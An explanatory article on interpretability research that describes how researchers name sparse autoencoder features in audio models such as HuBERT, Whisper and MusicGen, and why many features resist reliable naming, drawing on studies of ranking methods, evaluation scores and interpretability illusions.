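# Why some learned features in audio models resist naming, even after plotting and listening

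## What is a sparse feature, and how do researchers try to name one?

Audio models are neural networks that take in or produce sound. Whisper, from OpenAI, turns speech into text; MusicGen generates music; HuBERT turns speech into numerical descriptions that engineers use to build other systems. Each model passes long lists of numbers from layer to layer, and no engineer chose what those numbers should represent. Interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent after training.

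A sparse feature is one of thousands of units in a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much smaller network that researchers train to rewrite the audio model's internal numbers as a combination of a few of these features. Researchers then try to name each feature, mostly by plotting when it is active and listening to the recordings that activate it most. Many features can be named this way because they are active on one kind of sound, such as laughter or the consonant "m", and on little else. Other features never get a name that holds up. The plots and clips may mislead the listener, the feature may mix several patterns or cover only part of one, it may follow a simple property such as loudness, or it may be a by-product of the SAE's training.

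### From sound to activations

*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that takes a raw waveform with 16,000 samples a second. Seven convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the signal, shorten it by a factor of 320, leaving one list of numbers for each 20-millisecond slice of sound, or frame. In the smallest version of HuBERT, twelve further layers process the frames, and each layer outputs 768 numbers per frame, called activations. A ten-second clip has 500 frames, so a single layer produces 384,000 activations.

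A frame's activations can reflect much more than its own 20 milliseconds of audio, because the twelve later layers combine information from the frames before and after it. Hsu and colleagues hid stretches of audio and trained the model to predict which cluster of similar sounds each hidden frame belonged to, which it could only do by using the surrounding audio. They gave it no phonemes, words or sound labels.

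### Superposition

The obvious way to study these activations is to take one of the 768 positions in the list, called a unit, and look for the sounds that raise its value. Those sounds are often a jumble. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call units that respond to several unrelated things "polysemantic". Sadov, in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, looked at single units in the smallest Whisper model. One was strongly positive on the sound "j", weakly positive on "sh", "ch", "tr" and "s", and negative mostly on "s" but occasionally on "r" or "t". Sadov did not consider the positive responses strong evidence that the unit was polysemantic, since those consonants all sound a bit like "j". Whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends heavily on which sounds one considers unrelated.

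A network may end up with such units because it has more patterns to represent than dimensions. Suppose a layer has 768 dimensions but the training data contain several thousand patterns worth tracking. If every pattern needed a direction at right angles to all the others, the layer could represent at most 768. Elhage and colleagues propose that networks represent more by using directions that are only almost at right angles, of which a high-dimensional space has exponentially many. They call this superposition. It causes interference, because when one pattern is present, others with nearby directions look slightly present too. The interference stays low if each pattern is rare, which seems plausible for sound, since few frames contain a sneeze, a harpsichord and a "th" all at once.

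In their demonstration, a network had to represent five patterns in two dimensions. When the patterns were present most of the time, it kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each pattern was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a pattern at full strength also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour, and a later non-linear step must filter that out. Each of the two raw coordinates mixes at least four of the five patterns, so trying to name the coordinates one by one would fail, even though each of the five directions represents a single pattern.

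Superposition is a proposal about how a network stores patterns, while polysemanticity is an observation about what single units respond to. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition only as a possible cause of some polysemantic units.

Researchers again disagree about how much superposition explains in real networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the textbook examples, and estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of each neuron, counted separately) in one large language model have one main job. The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), still counts some neurons as truly polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron may fire on unrelated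 inputs, but contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A sceptical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), reports that larger language models need a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text, but that the number they need rises about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest.

All of this work is on image and language models, and it concerns neurons at the inner step of a layer, where a non-linear function acts on each unit separately. Audio researchers have mostly trained their SAEs on a layer's output, where, as Elhage and colleagues explain, single coordinates have no special status. If you rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, every coordinate changes but the model still computes exactly the same thing. So even if Cammarata is right, someone who studies layer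 outputs still needs a way to find the meaningful directions.

The same point somewhat weakens a striking audio result. In *AR&D*, Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate machine-written names for units in Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. Names for raw units averaged 2.13 out of 5, and names for SAE features averaged 4.29. But the raw units were coordinates of a layer's output, which are likely to be hard to name with or without superposition.

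### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the activations for one frame and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from those strengths. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, who studied HuBERT and Whisper, write it like this:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

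Here $x$ is the list of $d$ activations for one frame, with $d = 768$ in the HuBERT model they used, and $f(x)$ is the list of $m$ feature strengths, with $m = 6{,}144$, eight times as many. $W_{enc}$ is a table of weights with $m$ rows and $d$ columns, and $b_{enc}$ is a list of $m$ offsets. $W_{dec}$ is a table of weights with $d$ rows and $m$ columns, and $b_{dec}$ is a list of $d$ offsets. Training sets the values of all four. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. Column $j$ of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of feature $j$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, adds up the results, and then adds $b_{dec}$.

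Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

This is the squared difference between each original activation and its rebuilt value, summed over all $d$ positions.

The sparsity comes from $\sigma$. Write $h$ for the encoder's raw output, $W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}$, and $h_j$ for its entry for feature $j$. The Top-K rule is then:

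$$\sigma(h)_j = \begin{cases} h_j & \text{if } h_j \text{ is one of the } k \text{ largest entries of } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $k = 2$, the raw strengths (0.1, 3.2, 0.4, 1.7) become (0, 3.2, 0, 1.7). A feature can therefore be zero even when its pattern is present in the sound, because other features were stronger in that frame.

Instead of this cut-off, older SAEs used the L1 penalty, a term in the loss proportional to the sum of all the feature strengths. This penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that should be active. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026), a study of music models, gives this shrinkage as the reason for the move to Top-K. On Whisper, however, Sadov got lower reconstruction error with the L1 penalty, while Top-K made training more stable.

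Aparin and colleagues used a variant called Batch-Top-K, with $k = 50$. In this variant, $n$ frames share a total of $50 \times n$ active features, so a busy frame can have more than a quiet one. They trained a separate SAE on each encoder layer of HuBERT-base and Whisper-small. Each training step used 2,500 frames, or 50 seconds of sound, and the 200,000 steps covered just under 2,800 hours. By their estimate, an average batch was about 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds. They also tried a dictionary four times larger and saw little difference in reconstruction quality. When a trained SAE is run on new audio, the public code for *AudioSAE* selects features by a learned threshold instead of by ranking, so the number of active features is only roughly 50 per frame.

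The loss measures how accurately a dictionary rebuilds the activations from a few parts, regardless of whether a person could name those parts. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) expresses the hope that sparsity will encourage each feature to match a single concept, but sparsity does not guarantee this. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, a comparison of audio encoders, reports that in speech models the evidence for a label is spread over broad and rather polysemantic sets of SAE features. A dictionary can merge or divide patterns because of how it is constructed.

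### Plotting and listening

A trained SAE gives each feature a number and a direction, but no name. To name a feature, a researcher first runs a collection of clips through the audio model and the SAE, and stores the feature's strength in every frame. Aparin and colleagues used 1,000 clips of read speech, emotional speech and everyday sounds for their manual inspection.

Next the researcher ranks the clips. Each clip has hundreds of frames but needs a single score, and the choice of score matters. The *AudioSAE* code tabulates the highest value in each clip. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) took the average over the clip in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*. Faisal and colleagues multiplied the average by coverage, the share of frames in which the feature is active.

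A feature might respond to two ten-second clips of 500 frames each, reaching a strength of 10 for ten frames during a cough in one and staying at 0.3 for 250 frames during a hum in the other. The peak (10 against 0.3) and the average (0.2 against 0.15) both rank the cough first. Multiplying the average by coverage, the share of frames in which the feature is active, gives 0.004 for the cough and 0.075 for the hum. This ranks the hum first, so the researcher may well choose a different name. When Faisal and colleagues compared the scores on a dataset of sound events, names based on the product recovered 65% of the reference labels, against 42% for the average alone and 44% for coverage alone. However, the product ranks brief sounds such as clicks lower.

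For the top clips, the researcher then plots the feature's strength over time directly above the spectrogram, so that each peak lines up with the sound at that moment. Sadov's browser tool puts coloured bars on the spectrogram itself. Aparin and colleagues also cut a one-second window of spectrogram around each active frame and averaged the windows, which helped them identify two features in HuBERT's layer 11. Most of the energy came after the active frame for feature 3249, which marks the start of speech, and before it for feature 3081, which marks the end.

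Researchers then listen, which is less direct than looking. A single frame is too short to recognise, a difficulty Singh and colleagues raise for music. So the listener plays the active moment with its surroundings, or the whole clip, and has to guess which part activated the feature.

Someone then proposes a name. One person can do this for a few dozen features, but hardly for a whole dictionary of them. Singh and colleagues calculated that, for an SAE with 65,536 features, just playing ten ten-second clips per active feature would take about 18 hours, even if only 1% of the features were active. So they passed each feature's top ten clips to Gemini Flash 1.5, a general-purpose model that accepts audio, and asked it for a label. Others have used a captioning model to describe the clips and a language model to summarise what the captions share.

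Last, the researcher checks the name on sounds that weren't used to choose it. The check can range from playing a few new recordings and watching the plot to computing a score over thousands of clips.

### Feature 6106

Aparin and colleagues also started with a label and searched for a feature that matched it. In layer 4 of HuBERT, they found that feature 6106 detects whispered speech. For each feature that was active on clips labelled "whisper", they tried thresholds from the feature's lowest value to its highest, in steps of 0.1. At each threshold, they predicted "whisper" for every clip with a higher value and computed the F1 score. They counted a feature as a match if its score exceeded 0.5 at any threshold, and feature 6106 reached 0.6.

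F1 combines two quantities. Precision $P$ is the share of guesses that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of real cases that the guesses catch. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and it is high only when both are high.

Features that need different names can all score 0.6. In a test set with 100 whispered clips, one feature could activate on 60 of them and on 40 clips without whispering. Another could activate on only 43 whispered clips and nothing else, so it might track one kind of whispering or one actor's whispering. A third could activate on all 100 and on 133 other clips. "Whisper" is too narrow a name for that feature, which covers something broader, such as breathy noise in general.

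The score also depends on how common whispering is in the test set. Calling every clip a whisper scores 0.67 if half the clips are whispered and about 0.1 if one in twenty is. Whispering was one of many labels in the reference set, so its share was presumably small, which would put 0.6 well above the score from blind guessing. But the same clips were used to pick the feature, set the threshold and compute the score. With 6,144 features per layer to choose from, some of that 0.6 is probably luck, and the score would likely be a little lower on new recordings.

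It is also unclear what in a whisper the feature responds to. Whispered speech is quiet, noisy and lacks the vocal fold vibration that gives a voice its pitch. A feature that followed any one of these properties would do fairly well on the whisper label. An F1 score for that label alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but testing the feature on a sigh, a long "sh" and very soft ordinary speech would help.

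### What counts as a name

A reliable name predicts which new sounds will activate the feature. Someone who knows the name but has not seen the plots should be able to make these predictions clearly better than chance. Tigges and colleagues apply a similar standard to descriptions of language-model neurons. Given only the description, a second model could tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy against random text.

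Agreement about the top clips is a weaker test. The experts who gave Faisal and colleagues' names 4.29 out of 5 were listening to each feature's most representative clips, the same kind of clips that had produced the names. Their ratings show that the names suit those clips, but not that the feature is inactive elsewhere. For example, Aparin and colleagues found a feature for the syllable "ba", which their automatic pipeline labelled "a man is speaking". That label may be true of every clip the captioning model received, but it is a very poor predictor of when the feature is active, because men also say many other syllables.

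Researchers can give a feature a semantic description, which says what a listener would recognise. Sadov's Whisper dictionaries contain features for laughter, keyboard clacking and the consonant "m". A description can also be accurate without being semantic. Sadov's features also include ones for noise at the start of a recording, silence before speech and the pause after a repeated sound. These descriptions don't name an object or a word, but each predicts quite precisely when the feature should be active. Descriptions based on signal statistics are also of this second kind. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) maps features onto pitch, loudness and a simple measure of timbre, without trying to identify what made the sound.

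A feature may also have no description at all, though it can be hard to tell this from having one that nobody has found. Sadov lists one feature as "sirens, animal and infant cries" and another as "animal bleating, human laughter, bird calls". Such a list may only be an inventory of the top clips, which doesn't help predict the next one. The clips may also share a simple rule. Sirens and crying babies are both loud, high and sliding in pitch, and if the feature follows those properties, it has an accurate non-semantic description that nobody has written down yet. Singh and colleagues found a related case in MusicGen, where some features picked out clips that clearly belonged together but matched no term in music theory or ordinary language.

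## How often does naming fail in audio models?

Researchers do not yet know what share of an audio model's features cannot be named. The closest figure comes from a speech model, where 81% of the features tested failed an automatic check of their names. Most other published figures measure something else, such as how many features are active often enough to be worth labelling, or how many labels have a matching feature.

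### The closest figure: 684 names for 3,583 features

Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, studied Qwen3-TTS, a text-to-speech model that imitates a voice from a few seconds of recording. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on one layer and scored each feature on each recording by its highest value. They tried to name only the 3,583 features that at least 20 recordings activated strongly and at least 20 did not activate at all.

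For each feature, Gemini 3.5 Flash received five recordings that activated it strongly and five that did not, and described the difference. The name then had to pass three checks:

- Gemini had to find the one non-activating recording in a set of eleven, in at least three of five attempts. A random guess is right once in eleven.
- Given only the name, Gemini had to sort 20 new recordings into activating and non-activating with at least 75% accuracy.
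- Gemini wrote two more names, one from the same recordings and one from new ones, and compared each with the original. A match scored 1, an overlap 0.5 and a different name 0, and the average had to reach 0.5.

In a random sample of 500 features, 92 passed all three checks. Of all 3,583 features, 684 (19%) passed. Only 17 of 500 random directions in the same layer passed, so the SAE helped a good deal.

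The 81% that failed are features that one model, Gemini, did not name well from a handful of recordings. The recordings were up to 20 seconds long, and Gemini wasn't told which moment had activated the feature. This method suits properties that last for the whole recording, such as the speaker's voice. To name a feature that activates on the consonant "k", Gemini would have to notice that five recordings contain a "k" somewhere and five do not.

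The results fit this explanation. Diwan and colleagues grouped the speakers in each feature's strongest recordings by how similar their voices were. Features with five or fewer groups made up 19.5% of those tested but 63.7% of those that passed. So about 62% of the features tied to a few kinds of voice passed, compared with about 9% of the others. Diwan and colleagues suggest that voice quality may be easier for Gemini to perceive, describe and verify. If so, a better listener might name many of the features that failed.

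However, their human check suggests that some of the successes were weak. They took 50 features that had passed and 50 that had failed, and asked crowd workers whether each feature's name matched each of ten recordings, half of which activated the feature. The workers were right 64.4% of the time for names that had passed and 51.0% for names that had failed, compared with 50% for guessing. The accepted names therefore helped people only modestly, and the rejected ones were useless to them. Untrained listeners may miss fine differences between voices, but Gemini may also have accepted names that a person couldn't use.

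### Names for sounds and names for text

Some of the difficulty seems to come from sound itself, or at least from how well current models describe it. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) studies CosyVoice3, a speech model that processes written text and speech in a single sequence. The features its sparse autoencoders learn are therefore active mostly on text, mostly on speech, or on both, and the same procedure can label all of them.

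Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote each label from the feature's five strongest examples. It then rated how well the label fitted each example in a mix of weaker examples of the same feature and examples from other features. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen example of the feature gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen example from another feature. Guessing gives 0.5. The test covered 668 features of each of three types, all from one layer's dictionary of 16,384 features. The average AUROC was 0.921 for text features, 0.653 for audio features and 0.558 for features active on both.

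Here each audio clip given to Gemini was only one second long and centred on the moment the feature was active, so it was clear which part of the recording mattered. The audio labels still did much worse than the text labels. Part of the gap is probably because many text features respond to a single word or word fragment, such as "British", which makes them very easy to name.

These averages do not give a failure rate either. Some audio labels scored a perfect 1.0, including one for the consonant "k", so many others must have been close to chance. Koriagin and colleagues also warn that the same model wrote and scored the labels, which could inflate the results.

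### What the MusicGen counts measure

The counts from Singh and colleagues' study of MusicGen are much smaller and easy to misread as a success rate. They trained 40 dictionaries on five layers each of a small and a large MusicGen model, using two dictionary sizes and either 32 or 100 active features per frame. Their audio came from about 160,000 music clips, most around ten seconds long. Before labelling, they discarded every feature that was active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of the validation tracks.

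| MusicGen model | Features in each dictionary | Active per frame | Retained in each layer | Retained in all five layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Large | 65,536 | 100 | 131 to 2,344 | 3,286 |
| Large | 65,536 | 32 | 30 to 149 | 502 |
| Large | 8,192 | 100 | 25 to 407 | 716 |
| Large | 8,192 | 32 | 0 to 12 | 23 |
| Small | 32,768 | 100 | 4 to 59 | 131 |
| Small | 32,768 | 32 | 3 to 9 | 30 |
| Small | 4,096 | 100 | 0 to 6 | 9 |
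| Small | 4,096 | 32 | 0 | 0 |

The 40 dictionaries held about 1.1 million features in total, of which 4,697 were retained. About half of those came from one dictionary, which retained 2,344 of its 65,536 features (3.6%). The highest share retained was 5.0%, or 407 features from a dictionary of 8,192. Nine dictionaries retained none.

Singh and colleagues labelled only the features that passed their filter, which measures how many tracks a feature is active in. The filter therefore doesn't show that at least 95% of MusicGen's features have no name. They reasoned that very common features are probably diffuse and that very rare ones offer too few examples to interpret, and they describe the thresholds as heuristic. The filter could also exclude clear features. One that detects snare drums might be active in more than a quarter of the tracks, and one that detects theremins in fewer than 1%.

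The upper limit is also stricter than it looks, because a track counts if the feature is active in even one frame. The filter discards a feature that is active in only one of the 500 frames in every ten-second clip, because it appears in 100% of tracks despite being inactive 99.8% of the time.

A feature that survives the filter may still lack a good name. Singh and colleagues scored their labels with CLAP, a model that places sounds and text in one space, which makes it possible to measure how well a label fits a clip. In the large model, labels fitted better on average in the later layers, although the second layer had by far the most surviving features. They set no minimum score for labels because the best cut-off may depend on the music and the purpose, so there is no count of named and unnamed features, even among the 4,697.

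### Confidence in the best available label

Singh and colleagues also asked 80 people to judge labels. Half saw tags from Essentia, an audio analysis library whose classifiers choose from fixed lists of genres, moods and instruments. The other half saw labels that Gemini had written freely. Each person judged ten features, so the study covered 400 features per method, with one listener for each. Average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for the Essentia tags, roughly "fairly confident" on the study's scale, and 3.19 for the Gemini labels, roughly "somewhat confident".

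The score of 3.96 out of 5 does not show that about 80% of the names were right. Each listener heard three clips that activated the feature, chose the closest of five labels, and rated their confidence that it described what the clips had in common. The instructions did not offer "none of these" as an answer, so a listener who thought the clips had nothing in common still had to pick a label, and could express doubt only by giving a low rating or writing their own label.

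Like the experts who rated Faisal and colleagues' names, the listeners heard only clips that activated the feature, so a very general label such as "electronic" could do well. This may partly explain why listeners were more confident in the tags from fixed lists than in Gemini's more specific labels. Because each feature had one listener, the study can't show whether two people would have chosen the same label.

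### Starting from the label

Aparin and colleagues' label search, which linked feature 6106 to whispering, counts labels that have matching features rather than features that have names. It found features for laughter in layers 1 to 6 of HuBERT and layers 1, 6 and 9 of Whisper. It also found features for sighs and sneezing in both models, in various layers from 1 to 7. It did not reliably find features for animal sounds or breathing, and Aparin and colleagues suggest that the models spread these concepts over many features.

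That may be right, but the label could also be too broad. Suppose a feature is active on every dog bark and on nothing else, and barks make up a quarter of the clips labelled as animal sounds. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.25, so its F1 score is 0.4, below the 0.5 needed for a match. Barks would have to make up more than a third of the animal clips for the feature to match. The same study's captioning pipeline labelled one feature "birds chirping", which is narrower than "animal sounds".

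Many speech recordings contain audible breaths but aren't tagged "breathing", so a good breath detector could appear to produce many false positives. Koriagin and colleagues did find features for breaths in CosyVoice3, which shows that an SAE can isolate them in at least some models.

Even if a search found a matching feature for every label, it would not show how many features remain unnamed, because a few dozen of a dictionary's 6,144 features could cover all the labels.

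Another of Aparin and colleagues' results has the same limitation. They assigned a phoneme, one of the basic sounds of a language, to a feature if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. At least one active feature had the correct phoneme in 92% of test frames in Whisper's final layer and 89% in HuBERT's. Dozens of features can be active in a frame, so one correct match is fairly easy to get. The percentages are also of frames, so they don't measure how many features received a phoneme.

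### When features match no single class

*Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, an audit of seven audio encoders presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether features line up with labelled classes. Besides SAEs, it used sparse transcoders, which are similar but predict the next layer's activations instead of rebuilding those of the same layer. The best transcoder explained 99.8% of the variation in the next layer. Yet in one Whisper model, the audit found no "class-monosemantic routing", which roughly means that none of the paths it traced between layers served only one class.

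Across all the pairs of layers studied, the correlation between prediction accuracy and how neatly features matched single classes was only 0.123. Accuracy therefore accounted for about 1.5% of the variance in how neatly features matched classes. This means researchers can't use a dictionary's reconstruction score, which SAE papers routinely report, to estimate how many of its features will be nameable.

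The results for CLAP-HTSAT, a version of CLAP, were very different from Whisper's. On average, about eight SAE features held most of the evidence for a label. This isn't very surprising, since CLAP learns to match sounds to written descriptions, which often mention the same things as class labels. Whisper learns to transcribe speech, which depends less on telling the sound of a dog from the sound of a door.

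A feature that matches no class can still have a clear meaning. Sadov's Whisper feature for the consonant "m" would fail a test based on sound events such as barking or rain. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* gives a harder case from the music model MuQ. It describes a ring of 12 related features, one of which was active in a song in B-flat major whenever the chord was built on E-flat, the fourth note of that key. In other major keys, the ring followed the fourth note in the same way. Anyone who studied that one feature alone would probably name it "E-flat chords" and then find many E-flat chords in other keys that didn't activate it. Finding the rule requires comparing several of the features across several keys.

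### What to divide by

Measuring how often naming fails requires a sample of features that weren't selected for looking promising. Faisal and colleagues, for instance, ranked features by how similar their top clips were and named only the best 5,000, so their high human ratings can't be generalized to the whole dictionary. In *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Parra found that "a small subset" of high-variance units in a HuBERT dictionary consistently matched phonetic events. This is consistent with a low success rate, but the rate can't be calculated from it.

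The failure rate should probably be calculated over every feature that is active at least once on a large and varied collection of sound. Features that are never active have nothing to name, so researchers should report them separately. Rare features should still count, even if the only result for some is "too few examples to tell". The choice of denominator matters little in Qwen3-TTS, where counting as failures all 513 features that Diwan and colleagues left out would raise the rate from 81% to 83%. It would matter much more in MusicGen, because the filter removed at least 95% of every dictionary.

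Weighting features by how often they are active would also help. In an unweighted count, a feature active in a tenth of all frames counts the same as one active once an hour, but far more of the model's activity is left unexplained when the more frequent feature is unnamed.

It is possible to estimate how often naming fails without labeling a whole dictionary. Diwan and colleagues found a pass rate of 18.4% in a random sample of 500 features, close to the 19.1% they found by testing every eligible feature.

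## How can plots and clips hide a meaning or suggest a false one?

Some features have a clear meaning that the plots and clips don't show. Others seem clear only because of which clips the researcher happened to play. Both problems arise because an audio model works on slices of sound too short for a person to recognise.

### Short frames, long clips

A voice with a pitch of 100 hertz completes only two cycles in a 20-millisecond frame. Played alone, the frame is little more than a click. Singh and colleagues contrast this with text, where someone can read the words that activated a feature. Playing a longer clip brings in sounds unrelated to the feature. A ten-second street recording might contain footsteps, a bus, two voices and a bicycle bell. If the feature follows bicycle bells, most of its top clips will also contain traffic, and a listener may be tempted to name the feature "traffic".

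A plot of a feature's strength narrows the search, but the peak doesn't always fall on the sound that matters. A frame's activations also reflect the surrounding audio, so the same 20 milliseconds can activate a feature in one clip and not in another. In an extreme case, Sadov's feature for the pause after a repeated sound peaks during the pause, so playing only the active frames would produce near silence.

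For their automatic labels, Aparin and colleagues extracted every frame where a feature's strength exceeded 0.1, joined the frames together and divided the result into two-second segments of 100 frames each. If a feature is active for five frames at a time, a segment strings together 20 fragments, each a tenth of a second long. This removes the bus and the footsteps, but also the surrounding sound that may explain why the feature was active.

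Their averaged spectrograms keep half a second of sound on either side of the active frame. Averaging worked for the start and end of speech, but it would probably work much less well for a feature for rising pitch, since the rises would begin at different pitches and blur together. The scale of a plot can also mislead. If the software stretches each plot to fit its own highest value, a feature that peaks at 0.3 looks as strong as one that peaks at 10.

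### Three rankings of the same clips

Suppose a feature responds to noise with energy at all frequencies, and three ten-second clips of 500 frames activate it:

| Clip | Feature's activity | Peak | Mean | Share of frames active |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Door slam | 12 for 5 frames | 12 | 0.12 | 1% |
| Applause | 3 for 100 frames | 3 | 0.60 | 20% |
| Steady rain | 0.4 for 450 frames | 0.4 | 0.36 | 90% |

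The door slam comes first when clips are ranked by peak activation, the applause when they are ranked by mean, and the rain when they are ranked by share of active frames. In a large dataset, the top ten clips could be ten impacts, ten audiences or ten rainstorms, depending on the ranking. Each set would suggest a sensible name, but none of the names would describe the whole feature. Playing the top clips from all three rankings would at least show that the rankings differ.

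The comparison by Faisal and colleagues showed how much the choice of ranking matters in practice, but it did not include the peak.

### The top of the range

However the clips are ranked, the top ones may be unusual. Singh and colleagues raise this problem and use the ten strongest clips instead of the single strongest. But in a set of 10,000 tracks, a feature that passed their filter would be active in 100 to 2,500, so the top ten would make up only 10% to 0.4% of its active tracks. A feature whose top ten clips are all sirens might still be active mostly during violins and kettles, at moderate strength.

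Top clips can also lead to a name that is too broad, because they include no cases where the feature is inactive. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a language model feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored high on automated interpretability because it covered every case where the feature was active and the score gave little weight to other uses of "stop". The paper calls this an "illusion" of interpretability and warns that it gets worse as larger dictionaries learn more specific features.

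Researchers who study language models now often sample more widely. In *DECODE*, a tool for diagnosing bad explanations, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) took five examples from each quarter of a feature's range of strengths. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar procedure that adds up to ten top examples. It then tests each description on inactive examples, including some where a feature with a similar direction is active, which would be a good test for "stop".

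In most of the audio studies described so far, researchers still name features from the clips that activate them most strongly. Diwan and colleagues are a partial exception because they also gave Gemini recordings that didn't activate the feature. But sampling clips from the whole range of activations doesn't fully solve the problem, because some weak activations may come from the mixing of patterns and can make a fairly clean feature look messy.

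### A different dataset, a different name

Bolukbasi and colleagues named the problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They studied BERT, a language model from Google, and found that a single neuron's activations could seem to encode one simple concept when they actually encoded something far more complex. The same was true of weighted combinations of activations.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to the data, since common text collections cover only a narrow range of possible sentences. The sentences that activate a neuron most in one collection may therefore share an idea that those in another do not. The other cause is the geometry of BERT's activation space. If similar sentences lie close together there, the sentences furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble one another, so even a random direction could look meaningful.

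A feature that responds to high-frequency hiss might be most active on "sh" sounds in audiobooks, steam in a collection of sound effects, and cymbals in pop music. Someone who used only one of these collections might name the feature after the sound they found there, and would have no reason to doubt the name.

None of the 1,000 clips that Aparin and colleagues used for manual inspection came from a music dataset, although music made up nearly half of the audio that trained their SAEs. A feature for a musical pattern would still have had top clips in that set, but unless the everyday sounds included suitable instruments, those clips would have been whatever speech or noise activated the feature most.

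The data also affect which features a researcher can examine. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) measured the share of features in a language model's 131,000-feature dictionary that were active fewer than 200 times in a sample of text. That share fell to 15% on text closer to the training data. In a 16,000-feature dictionary, only about 10% of features were active that rarely on the original sample, which suggests that larger dictionaries learn more features specific to particular data.

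Random directions look much less meaningful under stricter checks. In Diwan and colleagues' study of Qwen3-TTS, a name had to predict new recordings, which is much harder than finding something in common among the top few clips. SAE features received a name that passed this test about five times as often as random directions did. A name that passes on one collection of speech could still fail on another kind of audio.

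### What captioners leave out

A description can lose the detail that matters, as when Aparin and colleagues' pipeline labelled a "ba" feature "a man is speaking". A captioning model described each two-second segment, and GPT-4o mini merged the captions into one label. The captioning model was trained mainly on music and everyday sounds, so it had little training in describing consonants. GPT-4o mini received only text, so it could not restore a detail that no caption mentioned. The pipeline did better on the kinds of sounds its captioning model was trained on, with labels such as "ringing alarms" and "guitar playing".

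"A man is speaking" could describe many other features that are active on male speech. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on language models, treats this as a separate problem from polysemanticity. In a descriptive collision, several features share one explanation, which may be true of each of them without identifying any one of them.

A newer captioning model will not necessarily produce better labels. Singh and colleagues gave four versions of Gemini each feature's ten top clips, joined end to end into about 100 seconds of music. The oldest version, Flash 1.5, produced the labels that fitted best according to CLAP. This result may reflect how CLAP scores labels as much as how well Gemini writes them, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that CLAP is a limited measure.

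A language model also usually supplies a shared theme whether or not there is one. Faisal and colleagues prompted theirs to "Describe the common sound-related concept present among these captions", which assumes the concept exists. When they replaced the top clips with random ones, the pipeline still produced names, with an F1 score of 0.15.

Some naming failures come from a poor explanation, and the best evidence of how many comes from a language model. Kim and colleagues asked three experts to inspect features from a dictionary of 16,384 and sort the failures. The experts blamed the explanation if the examples shared a pattern it didn't describe, and called the feature noisy if they could find no coherent pattern. They blamed the explanation in 5 of 21, 9 of 29 and 6 of 31 failures, or about a fifth to a third. These shares can't be applied to the whole dictionary, because the software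 had picked many of the features for being hard to classify.

The describer probably causes a larger share of naming failures in audio than in text, since Gemini's audio labels were much worse than its text labels in Koriagin and colleagues' study. The "noisy" category also needs some care, because a feature whose pattern an expert doesn't recognise will look as jumbled to them as one with no pattern.

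### Patterns without a word

Singh and colleagues found MusicGen features that seem to respond to groups of sounds for which music theory has no standard term. One was active on single sustained notes from any instrument. Another responded to bell-like sounds that beat, meaning their loudness rises and falls as two close frequencies move in and out of phase. A third responded to computer-sequenced piano in pop ballads, apparently because of its rigid timing and even loudness.

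All three do have usable descriptions, which Singh and colleagues wrote by hand, but they lack standard terms. This matters most for a classifier that must choose from a fixed list. Essentia cannot return "single sustained note" unless that label is on its list.

A feature is harder to name when the listener lacks the concept it tracks. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and is studying a direction that tracks entropy. Its activation rises when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it is polysemantic. Someone who had never thought about how sound energy is distributed across frequencies could easily make the same mistake about a feature that responds to a door slam, applause and rain.

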